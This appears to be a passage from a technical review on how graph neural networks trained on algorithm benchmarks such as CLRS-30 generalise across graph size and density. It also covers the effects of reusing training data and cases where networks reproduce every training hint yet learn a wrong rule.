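It helps to build the non-linear step into the architecture. In a shortest-path step, a node's new distance is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the weight of the connecting edge. If a network takes the minimum over messages, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. A network that sums messages must learn to imitate the minimum, and may succeed only within the training range. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that networks with minimum aggregation approximate the correct distances on arbitrary graphs once their regularised training loss is close enough to its lowest possible value. Un-normalised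 sums can void guarantees of this kind, according to *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026).

Networks also need varied training data to extrapolate linear functions accurately. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated a linear function much less accurately when one input dimension had the same value in every training example. A graph generator that keeps the degree almost constant creates nearly the same situation for any network that can detect the degree.

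The difference between these operations looks minor in formulas. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) write more than 200 architectures in one notation in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*. In that notation, GIN multiplies the node vectors by the adjacency matrix A, which sums each node's neighbours, and a common version of GraphSAGE multiplies them by D⁻¹A, which also divides the sum by the node's degree.

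### Giving the network the degree directly

Some networks receive each node's degree as an input. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested how this affects breadth-first search on SALSA-CLRS, a sparser successor to CLRS-30. SALSA-CLRS lowers the edge probability p as graphs grow, so the average degree rises only from 6.4 at 16 nodes to 15.1 at 800, counting each node's link to itself. Their network averages over each node's neighbours and receives the node's degree divided by eight. They trained it with 23 different random seeds on graphs of up to 16 nodes, then tested it on 800-node random graphs of increasing density.

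| Average degree in test graphs | Average steps to the farthest node | Node accuracy | Graph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.9 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 13 | 4.0 | 88.4% | 54.0% |
| 17 | 3.9 | 53.2% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 3.0 | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| 33 | 3.0 | 26.1% | 0.0% |

All these graphs have the same number of nodes, and the searches become shorter as density rises, so neither graph size nor search length can explain the fall in accuracy. At the two highest densities, the network does about as well as a rule that points every node to its lowest-numbered neighbour.

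Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi confirmed the cause by changing only the degree input. When they set it to a constant for every node, without retraining, all the networks gave correct answers on all 21 of their test sets. Networks trained without the input also made no errors. Breadth-first search doesn't need the degree, but the networks trained on a narrow range of degrees had not learned to ignore it.

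Some networks with sums failed even without the degree input. On long chains of dense clusters, where nodes have 15 to 18 neighbours against a training median of 5, networks with means never failed. After Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi replaced the means with sums, 15 of 23 networks failed, marking nodes as reached either before the search arrived or too late. Across two training methods, 25 networks with sums failed. Rescaling one of the two sums in each network to its typical size in training repaired 15 of the 25, so the size of the sums accounts for much of the problem but not all.

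Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi repaired the network with the degree input by adding 200 dense graphs, with an average degree of about 15, to the 6,000 in the training set. Every network then solved every test set. The additions raised the largest degree input in training to about 2.25, but the networks also solved test graphs with inputs of up to 4.6. Training data evidently don't have to include every test degree, at least for this task. The choice of training graphs still matters, since adding 2,000 sparse grids lowered node accuracy on the benchmark's 800-node random graphs from 58% to 44%.

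### Messages over the complete graph

In the message-passing baseline of CLRS-30, every node receives messages from all nodes, including itself, so each node receives 16 messages in training and 64 in testing at any density. Changing p changes only how many of those messages come from real neighbours.

The network must learn to suppress messages from nodes that aren't neighbours. At p = 0.5, a node has an average of 7.5 non-neighbours in training and 31.5 in testing. With maximum aggregation, a single wrongly large message can change the result. If each non-neighbour had an independent 1% chance of sending one, the chance of at least one error at each node and step would rise from about 7% in training to 27% in testing.

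The position experiments by Mahdavi and colleagues included both a fully connected model and one restricted to the edges of the graph. With random positions, the two scored within about one point of each other on maximum subarray, string matching and matrix chain order. This is expected, because those problems have no graph of their own and both models use the complete graph. On topological sort, the model restricted to edges scored 84.17%, against 70.06% for the fully connected one, and it was also about six points ahead on depth-first search. The fully connected runs also gave each node extra random features, which could have affected the scores, but the close agreement on the other three tasks suggests that these features made little difference.

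The original baselines don't show the same advantage. On the graph algorithms alone, Veličković and colleagues report an average of 62.79% for the fully connected message-passing network and 60.25% for the more restricted pointer graph network. The pointer graph network's higher overall score came from other families of algorithms, especially divide and conquer and searching. Restricting messages to edges also has drawbacks, because the number of messages then varies with the density and information needs several steps to reach distant nodes.

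### Networks that fit small graphs and fail on large ones

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of the problem of changing neighbourhoods in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. They start with the simple task of counting a graph's edges. A one-layer network can do this on a graph of any size by summing all node degrees and halving the total, since the sum counts each edge twice.

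Suppose that the network computes a + b × degree for each node and adds the results. The correct solution is a = 0 and b = 1/2. If every node in every training graph has four neighbours, the right answer is two edges per node, so any a and b with

a + 4b = 2

fit the training data perfectly. One of these solutions is a = 2 and b = 0, which ignores the edges and doubles the number of nodes. On a graph where every node has eight neighbours, it finds only half of the edges.

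Gradient descent has no bias towards the correct solution. Each update changes a and b in the ratio 1 to 4, so training stops wherever that path from the random starting point meets the line of perfect fits. The probability that it meets the line exactly at a = 0 and b = 1/2 is zero. Favouring small weights doesn't lead to the correct solution either, because the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights is a = 2/17 and b = 8/17. Yehudai and colleagues proved corresponding results for one-layer networks trained on data without enough variety.

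To extend the argument to deeper networks, they define local patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature. Its 1-pattern consists of its feature and the number of neighbours with each feature. In general, its d-pattern consists of its (d − 1)-pattern and the number of neighbours with each (d − 1)-pattern. If all nodes have the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of its neighbours.

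A network with d rounds of message passing must give the same output to any two nodes with the same d-pattern. Conversely, Yehudai and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of outputs, some network with d + 2 layers produces exactly those outputs. In principle, a network can therefore act as a lookup table, giving the right answer for every pattern in the training data and an arbitrary answer for all others.

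They derive two theorems from this. If every test graph contains a node with a pattern absent from training, then for any task of predicting a number for a whole graph that a d-layer network can solve, some network is perfect on the training distribution and arbitrarily wrong on every test graph. For predictions about single nodes, let A be any set of patterns with a probability below ε in training. Some network then has an error rate below ε in training, and on the test distribution its error rate is as high as the largest test probability of any such set:

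Δ(ε) = max P_test(A), over all A with P_train(A) < ε

For ER graphs with p = 0.5, let A contain every pattern with more than 15 neighbours. The probability of A is zero at n = 16 and about 99.998% at n = 64. For a task that meets the theorem's conditions, a network trained at n = 16 could therefore have almost no training error and be wrong on nearly every test node at n = 64.

The theorems concern networks that sum over neighbours and graphs with a finite set of node features and no edge weights. They don't transfer directly to a network with maximum aggregation, which can't count identical messages. But each node in CLRS-30 has its own position scalar, so a network could use a separate coordinate to detect a neighbour at each of the sixteen training positions, then count the active coordinates. Maximum aggregation therefore makes it harder to fit the neighbourhood size but doesn't prevent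 it.

#### Does training find these solutions?

The theorems show that bad solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether it does by training a graph network on labels from a second graph network with fixed random weights. Because both networks had the same kind of architecture, a solution that works at every size was certain to exist. They trained on ER graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and p = 0.3, and the error on validation graphs of the same kind was effectively zero.

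When they kept p at 0.3 and increased the test graphs to up to 150 nodes, the error grew steadily. When they lowered p to keep the average degree constant, the error stayed much lower. They also tested 100-node graphs with p from 0.05 to 0.5. The error was smallest at p = 0.15, where the average degree of about 15 is close to that of the training graphs. Doubling the number of nodes evidently increased the error less than changing the neighbourhood sizes did. Deeper networks transferred less well, as one would expect if they can distinguish more patterns.

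### When the neighbourhood is the whole graph

Mahdavi and colleagues object that this theory becomes vacuous for algorithms. The networks in Yehudai's experiments had one to three layers, so each node's output depended on a small part of the graph. A network that imitates an algorithm applies its processor many times, sometimes more often than the graph has nodes, so the relevant neighbourhood often contains the entire graph. In ER(64, 0.5), two rounds of messages are nearly always enough to reach every node.

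If the pattern around a node covers the whole graph, graphs of different sizes will generally have different patterns even when their degrees match. The theorems then allow failure at every new size and on every task, so they cannot explain why networks do well on breadth-first search but badly on depth-first search. Matching the degrees also does not guarantee success, because a larger graph may require a longer chain of reasoning.

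The objection limits what the theorems can predict, but the simpler mechanism still applies, because a sum over 32 neighbours is outside the range of sums over 8 however many steps follow. Only an experiment can determine how much each change matters for a given algorithm.

### Changing size and degree separately

Mahdavi and colleagues ran such an experiment with regular graphs, in which every node has exactly the same number of neighbours, K. This let them control the degree completely, whereas an Erdős–Rényi graph always has some variation. They compared three conditions:

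| Condition | Nodes, training to test | Neighbours per node, training to test |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 16 to 32 | 4 to 4 |
| Degree only | 32 to 32 | 4 to 8 |
| Both | 16 to 32 | 4 to 8 |

For each condition, they trained the network without hints on 100,000 graphs and tested it on 1,000. The network passed messages only along the graph's edges. They used nine of the benchmark's graph algorithms and left out articulation points and bridges, which would have needed special test graphs to make cheating solutions fail.

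Node accuracy is the share of nodes answered correctly:

| Algorithm | Size only | Degree only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.92% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.94% | 99.81% | 99.84% |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.57% | 99.40% | 99.48% |
| Strongly connected components | 94.18% | 96.19% | 94.45% |
| Topological sort | 93.76% | 98.56% | 94.30% |
| Depth-first search | 81.76% | 98.91% | 74.63% |
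| Prim | 95.33% | 85.72% | 87.02% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.51% | 51.98% | 63.84% |
| Kruskal | 61.66% | 51.69% | 49.80% |
| Mean | 87.85% | 86.92% | 84.82% |

Graph accuracy counts a graph only if every node in it is correct:

| Algorithm | Size only | Degree only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.77% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 98.17% | 94.37% | 95.10% |
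| Bellman–Ford | 87.53% | 82.97% | 84.93% |
| Strongly connected components | 64.40% | 75.63% | 65.57% |
| Topological sort | 52.02% | 80.97% | 54.12% |
| Depth-first search | 3.67% | 81.57% | 0.13% |
| Prim | 53.20% | 4.47% | 6.67% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Kruskal | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mean | 50.75% | 57.77% | 45.17% |

Doubling the number of nodes hurt the network more on depth-first search, while doubling the degree hurt it more on Prim's algorithm. On depth-first search, doubling the degree hardly affected the network, which still got 98.91% of nodes right, but it got only 81.76% right when the number of nodes doubled. On Prim's algorithm, it got 95.33% right when only the size changed and 85.72% when only the degree did. The differences are far larger for whole graphs. The network solved 81.57% of the depth-first searches completely when the degree changed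 and 3.67% when the size changed. For Prim's algorithm, it solved 4.47% completely when the degree changed and 53.20% when the size changed.

The position scalars probably explain part of the result for depth-first search. In the size-only condition, the spacing between positions shrinks from 1/16 to 1/32, while in the degree-only condition it stays at 1/32. Depth-first search also runs for longer on graphs with more nodes.

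Prim's algorithm repeatedly adds the lightest edge from the current tree to a new node, so more neighbours mean more candidates. If a node has d edges with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the lightest weight averages 1/(d + 1), as does the gap between it and the next lightest. Both averages fall from 0.20 to 0.11 when d rises from 4 to 8. The network must then distinguish weights that are smaller and closer together than those it usually saw in training. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the weak results for Kruskal's algorithm, which also compares edge weights.

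They conclude from the lower means in the third condition that the two changes together are harder than either alone. For node accuracy, this conclusion depends heavily on depth-first search. Without that algorithm, the mean is higher under both changes (86.09%) than under the change of degree alone (85.42%). Only depth-first search and Kruskal's algorithm did worse under both changes than under either alone. One possible reason is that more nodes lengthen the paths through a graph while more neighbours shorten them, so the effects partly cancel out. The degree-only networks also trained on graphs of 32 nodes and the others on graphs of 16, so the conditions differ in their training graphs as well as their test graphs.

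The experiment is also milder than CLRS-30, which multiplies both the size and the average degree by about four. If the nodes in the experiment's regular graphs had no features, every node would have the same local pattern at every size, and the theory of Yehudai and colleagues would give no reason to expect failures in the size-only condition. The failures that do occur there must come from what the problems add to the graph, such as positions and edge weights, or from errors that build up over the run.

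### Transfer across sizes and densities

In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) varied density and size over a wider grid, on a different problem. They trained neural networks to estimate how much each agent contributes to the maximum flow through a graph when each agent controls some of the edges. For each setting, they generated 200,000 random graphs, with 20, 50 or 100 nodes and p between 0.5 and 1.0. They then tested networks trained at one setting on the others.

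Networks trained on complete graphs (p = 1.0) failed at every other density. In a complete graph, every intermediate node links directly to both the source and the destination, so the maximum flow reduces to paths of two steps, and the networks never had to handle longer paths in training. Two of the three architectures did well on complete graphs after training on sparser ones. Training at p between about 0.5 and 0.7 gave the most reliable transfer overall.

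Networks trained on small graphs also did better on large graphs than networks trained on large graphs did on small ones. The size gap still mattered, as networks trained on 20 nodes did worse at 100 than those trained on 50. The most robust architecture was GINE, a relative of GIN, whose original form sums over neighbours. Summing therefore does not prevent generalisation on every task, although these networks had far more training data than CLRS-30 provides and received the degrees as inputs.

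Very uneven degrees can limit transfer too, not just a change in average degree. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) examines models that predict how quantities such as infection levels change over time on a graph. Models trained on 64-node graphs transferred less well to larger graphs when degrees were very uneven, even though the training and test graphs shared the same settings for degree distribution and clustering. In such graphs, a few nodes have very many neighbours, and the largest degree tends to grow with the graph. In real data, density can change as well. In a dataset from the social network Bluesky that Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *GraphBench*, the test graph is denser than the training graph because interactions between users accumulate over time.

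#### Whether to keep the density or the degree constant

The experiments by Yehudai and colleagues suggest lowering p as graphs grow, so that the degree stays the same. A newer theory, in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), points towards keeping p fixed instead. It divides the adjacency matrix by the number of nodes, which makes graphs of different sizes comparable, and treats each graph as a sample from a graphon, a function that gives the strength of connection between any two kinds of node. For an Erdős–Rényi graph, the graphon is the constant p.

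They bound the difference between a network's outputs on two graphs by three terms: a sampling error for each graph and the mismatch between the two graphons. The sampling errors shrink as the graphs grow. ER(16, 0.5) and ER(64, 0.5) have the same graphon, so the mismatch is zero. Keeping the average degree at 7.5 would require p = 0.12 at 64 nodes, which would make the graphs less alike by this measure.

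The two theories make different assumptions about how a network combines messages. A network that adds them up responds to the number of neighbours, so keeping the degree constant keeps its inputs in the range it was trained on. If the network instead divides the sum by the number of nodes, it responds to the proportion of nodes that are neighbours, which a fixed p preserves. A benchmark that compares several architectures at one fixed p therefore gives some of them a larger shift than others.

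Neither kind of matching guarantees correct answers. Zhu and colleagues bound how much a network's output changes, which is useful when graphs from the same source should receive the same label. But an algorithm's correct output can change completely after a small change to the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of depth-first search on a ring of nodes, where removing one node reverses the direction of the search and therefore all the remaining pointers.

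## What goes wrong when training data are generated once and reused?

Veličković and colleagues trained each baseline for 10,000 steps on batches of 32 problems, or 320,000 problems in all. The stored training set has only 1,000 trajectories per algorithm, so a full run uses each one about 320 times. The selected network may have seen each trajectory fewer times, because early stopping keeps the version with the best validation score. The whole benchmark takes only about an hour to generate, so more training problems could have been generated.

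A stored dataset gives every research group the same examples, but a model can train on them so many times that fitting them is no longer evidence that it can solve new problems.

### Memorised answers, missing graphs and a familiar test set

A network can memorise the stored answers. In a sixteen-node problem with one output pointer per node, each pointer has sixteen possible targets, so recording it takes four bits. The outputs of all 1,000 problems therefore take at most 64,000 bits. The message function in Ibarz and colleagues' network has about 131,000 weights, so it can probably store these outputs.

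However, memorised answers don't help with new problems, so the message-passing baseline must have learned rules that carry over to other sixteen-node problems to get its high validation scores. Average validation scores fell when Mahdavi and colleagues removed the hints but kept the 1,000 training problems. The message-passing network's score fell from 96.63% to 93.83%, and that of a graph attention network, which weights messages by their learned relevance, fell from 95.66% to 78.83%. A plausible reason is that final answers alone contain too little information. Veličković and colleagues had warned that a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the algorithm.

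A small set can also lack whole kinds of graph. An ER(16, 0.5) graph has about a 1 in 2,048 chance of being disconnected, nearly always because a single node has no neighbours. A set of 1,000 such graphs has a 61% chance of containing no disconnected graph. In that case, the network never trains on a breadth-first search that leaves a node unreached, even when the set is repeated 320 times. A set of 100,000 graphs would contain about 49 disconnected ones.

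Fresh data from the same generator help less as the training graphs grow, and changing the generator is more effective than drawing more samples from it. With 32 nodes, only about one graph in 67 million is disconnected, so a generator with a fixed edge probability p would almost never produce one.

Researchers can also overfit to a stored test set without training on it. If a group tries many versions of a network and keeps the one that scores best on the same 32 test problems, part of that version's advantage will be luck with those problems. The group could detect this by drawing a new test set, but not by adding training data.

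### From 1,000 training problems to 100,000

Mahdavi and colleagues enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 problems per task and left the validation and test sets unchanged. Over their usual 20,000 steps, this would reduce the number of times a network trains on each problem from 640 to 6.4. The mean test score over 24 tasks rose from 60.93% to 69.23%. The larger set was still stored and reused, so the experiment measures the effect of much less reuse, not of online generation.

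They also published scores for twelve of the tasks with the small training set. The table shows seven of these and the mean of all twelve, for a message-passing network that uses the problem's own edges. It gives two scores for the large set because the paper doesn't make clear whether the networks in the small-set comparison used even or random positions.

| Task | 1,000 problems | 100,000, even positions | 100,000, random positions |
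|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points | 49.78% | 88.92% | 89.86% |
| Prim | 64.34% | 83.84% | 81.79% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 25.92% | 35.39% | 35.04% |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.16% | 98.83% | 98.84% |
| Depth-first search | 26.19% | 25.03% | 30.55% |
| Matrix chain order | 94.81% | 73.65% | 92.34% |
| Sorting | 48.73% | 10.06% | 6.41% |
| Mean of twelve tasks | 70.07% | 71.40% | 73.00% |

The score on the articulation points task rose by about 40 points. Articulation points are rare in dense graphs, and although the benchmark uses sparser graphs for this task, a thousand examples may still include too few of the ways in which removing one node can disconnect a graph. The score on depth-first search hardly changed, which fits the earlier evidence that its main difficulties are graph size and long runs.

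Training on more sixteen-element lists made the networks much worse at sorting longer ones. The networks trained on the large set still sorted every sixteen-element validation list correctly, so the validation score didn't reveal the drop. Mahdavi and colleagues don't explain it. The larger set may have let the networks fit sixteen-element lists more precisely with a rule that works only at that length.

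The mean of these twelve tasks rose by only one to three points, so most of the overall gain must have come from other tasks. Binary search is probably one of them. Without hints, a network trained on 1,000 problems scored 7.06% on it, and one trained on 100,000 scored 93.20%. The second network also trained for twice as many steps, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

Mahdavi and colleagues call the larger set "a remedy to the low-data regime and not a solution". They wanted to remove overfitting so that the test would measure how well networks handle larger problems. With 100,000 training problems, the message-passing network still averaged only 69% on the larger test problems, compared with about 96% on validation problems. Scarce data can explain little of that gap, because the network already did well on new problems of the training size.

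### Stored and freshly drawn test problems

In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues drew new test problems at each evaluation, using the same settings and number of problems as the stored test set. They used the stored set only for their main comparison with earlier models. They found no significant difference between scores on the stored and fresh problems.

This is evidence that, at least in 2022, researchers had not tuned their methods to the particular test problems. Reuse had instead made the stored training set unreliable. Ibarz and colleagues considered that set easier to overfit to and replaced it with online generation. They trained for 10,000 batches of 32, as Veličković and colleagues had, but drew new problems for each batch.

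A test set of 32 problems can reveal only fairly large differences, though, because errors within one graph tend to occur together. The check also came early in the benchmark's history, so it cannot rule out tuning by later groups. Because the fresh problems came from the same generator, the comparison could not detect a weakness common to all the graphs that generator produces.

### Fresh and reused data in other fields

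How much harm does reuse do in general? Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, studied this question with image classifiers. They trained two copies of each network for the same number of steps, one on a stored set and the other on new images throughout. They then split the test error into two parts:

error with reused data = error with fresh data + bootstrap error

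The bootstrap error is how much worse a network performs when it trains on reused data instead of fresh data. Measuring it required far more images than the standard CIFAR-10 dataset contains, so researchers generated six million similar ones with an image model and labelled them with an accurate classifier. They trained one copy of each network with 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other with a single pass over five million.

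Nakkiran and colleagues tested 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures and measured soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The two copies of each architecture often had test errors within three percentage points of each other, so a hundred passes over the data did little harm.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the two copies only until the one with stored data had a training error below 1%. After that point, it has almost nothing left to learn from its data, while the copy with fresh images can continue to improve. A larger stored set helps mainly by delaying this point. The bootstrap error was larger for small datasets and without data augmentation (altering stored images, for example by cropping or flipping them).

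CLRS-30 has both of these disadvantages. Its training set is fifty times smaller than the stored image set, and the usual augmentation methods often change the correct answer. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of Mixup, which averages two training inputs and their labels. In sorting, the correct order for the average of two lists is generally not the average of their two orders. Researchers can generate fresh problems instead.

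Reuse did much more harm in computer games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of sixteen simple games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents by trial and error on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million time steps, then tested them on the full range of levels.

Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game. They needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many games, performance on the training levels also improved once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a kind of curriculum.

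Cobbe and colleagues also tried an extreme form of reuse, with the levels always in the same order. An agent started at the first level, moved on when it succeeded and returned to the start when it failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

The two studies probably differ mainly in how much variety the stored data contained. Fifty thousand images were varied enough for the classifiers to learn from over many passes, whereas the agents could memorise what to do in a few hundred levels. Both studies tested on new examples from the training distribution, as the validation set of CLRS-30 does, and not on larger problems like those in its test set.

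### When repeated examples help

Fresh data are not always better. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers on three mathematical tasks and varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. One task was to multiply two whole numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Each model trained on 600 million examples in total:

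| Distinct examples | Average repetitions | Average accuracy | Models above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Models with unlimited data always answered 0 and did no better than chance. In a longer run, none of the 19 unlimited-data models had learned the task even after two billion examples. Models trained on sets of ten million examples or fewer overfitted, and only sets of intermediate size worked well. Charton and Kempe generated new test problems at every evaluation, so the models trained on intermediate-sized sets could not have gained their advantage by memorising the test.

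The pattern was similar for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Charton and Kempe counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could recognise. After about a billion training examples, models with 25 million distinct examples recognised 62 on average, compared with 27 for models with unlimited data. Models with one million distinct examples stopped improving at 21. On the third task, finding the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix, four of thirty models with limited data reached 99% accuracy, but none of the five models with unlimited data did.

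Charton and Kempe then combined the two kinds of data. For the common-divisor task, they drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed set of 50,000 and generated the rest fresh. In a run of 600 million training examples, each member of the fixed set appeared about 3,000 times. These models recognised 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for models that saw only fresh examples. A random choice of repeated examples worked about as well as a careful one. But the method failed when repeated and fresh examples were in separate batches.

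#### Why repetition can speed up learning

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other tasks and proposed a cause. In one task, each input is a row of twenty numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them, which the network has to identify. The network learned the task in 1,500 steps with a stored set of 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 when each step used all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step on the small set also required much less computation, so the total fell by about 99%.

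Every step in this comparison used the whole dataset, so both networks saw each of their examples once per step, and the number of repetitions can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to sampling bias, the chance deviation of a random sample from the full distribution. This deviation is larger in small datasets because it shrinks roughly as 1/√N for a sample of N examples.

In a two-layer network, the first layer has to learn which inputs are relevant, but it learns slowly if the second layer's weights start small, because the size of its updates depends on those weights. The sampling bias of a small training set makes the second layer's weights grow sooner, so the first layer learns faster. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified network and a product of two inputs. In experiments, an initial phase on a small set sped up learning about as much with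 random labels as with correct ones, so the benefit can't depend on learning the task from the repeated examples. Adjusting the initial weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the advantage of small sets.

According to the 2025 study *The emergence of sparse attention*, repeated examples help a transformer learn some weights faster, so it attends to the relevant tokens sooner. This then helps it learn from the examples that do not repeat.

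Repetition has also helped in fine-tuning language models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of training, more passes over fewer worked solutions gave better results than a larger set. Solutions that ended in a wrong answer often worked as well as correct ones, which again suggests that repetition does more than teach the content of the examples.

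Despite this gain, repetition may make a model more vulnerable to later fine-tuning. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that a model trained on repeated mathematical solutions lost more of its ability during further fine-tuning than a comparison model did. The difference was 36 points in one kind of later training and 73 in another. The study's controls suggest that the repeated text caused the extra loss.

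### How both findings can hold

Whether reusing data helps depends largely on whether the network is struggling to learn the task or already fits its training data. In the multiplication task, models with unlimited data never began to learn, and repetition helped them find a rule. Most networks on CLRS-30 don't have this difficulty, since they score close to 100% on new sixteen-node problems. Faster learning would help them little, but more varied data could rule out some of the wrong rules that fit the training data.

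The size of the stored set matters too. Repetition helped with multiplication when the set had 25 or 50 million examples but failed when it had 10 million or fewer, whereas 16,384 examples were enough to speed up learning in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The threshold evidently depends on the task, so we can't tell from these results whether the 1,000 trajectories of CLRS-30 are enough for repetition to help. The number of repetitions alone is a poor guide to whether reuse helps. In the common-divisor task, examples repeated 3,000 times were useful because three quarters of the training data were fresh.

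Charton and Kempe also tested their models on the same distribution as the training data, so their results show that repetition can help a model learn a rule for that distribution, but not that the rule will work on larger problems. The fall in sorting scores reported by Mahdavi and colleagues shows that a model can learn a rule that works on the training distribution but does worse on larger problems.

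Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a small training set to speed up learning and ending with one large enough for good generalisation. Neither Mahdavi and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues tried such a schedule on CLRS-30. It would be most promising on tasks where networks still fail on problems of the size they were trained on, such as finding the longest common subsequence of two strings. On that task, the message-passing network scored only 75% in validation even with 100,000 training problems.

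## Can a model match every training step and still have learned the wrong rule?

Hints give a network much more to fit than final answers do, because they specify the correct state after every step. Two studies from autumn 2026 cast doubt on whether reproducing every hint shows that a network has learned the rule for a single step, which it could then repeat on larger problems. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found breadth-first search networks that reproduced every training hint but had learned a wrong rule. Mylonas and Spyropoulos found an insertion-sort network that often reached the answer long before the algorithm it was supposed to imitate.

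### Perfect hints and a failed search

The training set for breadth-first search contained 6,000 random graphs from the SALSA-CLRS generator, with 4 to 16 nodes and varying edge probabilities. These graphs are shallow, so the search reaches every node within five steps in 99% of them and within eight in the rest.

The hint at each step is a mask that marks the nodes the search has reached. The network predicts this mask and uses its own prediction in the next step. It also carries a hidden state of 128 numbers for each node between steps, and it receives each node's degree divided by eight as an input. At every step, the network combines each node's hidden state with the average of its neighbours' states and takes the maximum of the neighbours' mask values. The search needs only this maximum, so a correct network could ignore both the hidden state and the degree.

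Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi built two families of deep test graphs. The first is mazes, which are sparse, with about two neighbours per node. The largest mazes take 403 steps to search on average. The second is chains of cliques, which are groups of sixteen nodes that all link to each other. The longest chains have 64 cliques and take about 77 steps to search, and each node has 15 to 18 neighbours.

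All 23 networks, trained with different random seeds, solved the mazes perfectly, and 17 also solved the long chains. The other six timed the search correctly at first but then marked distant nodes as reached before the search got to them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. In one example, the network made no mistakes until step 16 and had marked the entire graph by step 17.

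| Flooding network | Median step of first early mark | Nodes marked early | Lowest uniform degree input that causes a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 92% | 1.4 |
| B | 10 | 81% | 1.9 |
| C | 16 | 74% | 1.6 |
| D | 23 | 57% | 1.9 |
| E | 24.5 | 55% | 2.0 |
| F | 42 | 22% | 2.0 |

When the network floods a region, marking all its nodes at once, the final mask is still correct because the search would have reached every node eventually. The output pointers are less accurate because they depend on when nodes are reached. Each node points to its lowest-numbered neighbour among those reached one step earlier, and most nodes in a flooded region have no such neighbour.

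All six networks could still reproduce every training hint because the training graphs contain almost no evidence about long searches. Of the 61,200 nodes in these graphs, the search reaches only 156 after step five. A rule that marked every node as reached at step nine would not contradict any training hint.

### What sets off the flood

The mazes show that depth alone doesn't cause the flood. The six networks also timed the search perfectly on chains with cliques of four or eight nodes, which were about as deep as the others. They failed only with cliques of sixteen, where the degree input is between about 1.9 and 2.25. In training, the largest input was 1.88, and 99% of nodes had an input of at most 1.38.

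To find the cause, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi changed parts of the computation at test time without changing the trained weights. In one test, they set the hidden state to zero every four steps but kept the mask. Five of the six faulty networks then timed the search correctly to the last node, while the sixth flooded by step five. None of the healthy networks got worse. The fault in the five repaired networks must therefore build up in the hidden state.

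They also gave every node the same degree input and then raised it. Network C first flooded after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after 2 steps at 3.0. At 1.9, all six networks flooded on mazes, marking at least 90% of the nodes early. So a high value for the input that describes density can cause flooding even when the graph isn't dense.

Holding the input at 1.0 or 0.5 removed every flood and the errors on dense 800-node graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi wrote down their expectations before each experiment, and had given this change a 50% chance of having no effect.

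#### Counting steps or drifting

A hidden state could cause a flood at a certain step in two ways. It could count steps and mark everything once the count is high enough, or it could drift towards "reached" whenever the degree input is unusually high. To distinguish these, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi held the input at a typical value of 1.0 for the first k steps and then restored the true value. If the flood normally starts at step t*, the two explanations predict that it now starts at

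counting: max(t*, k + 1)

drift: k + t*

Network C normally floods at step 16. After 32 steps with the typical input, it should flood at step 33 if it is counting and at step 48 if it is drifting. It flooded at step 40. By a criterion fixed in advance, three of the six networks matched the drift prediction, three fell between the two predictions, and none matched the counting prediction.

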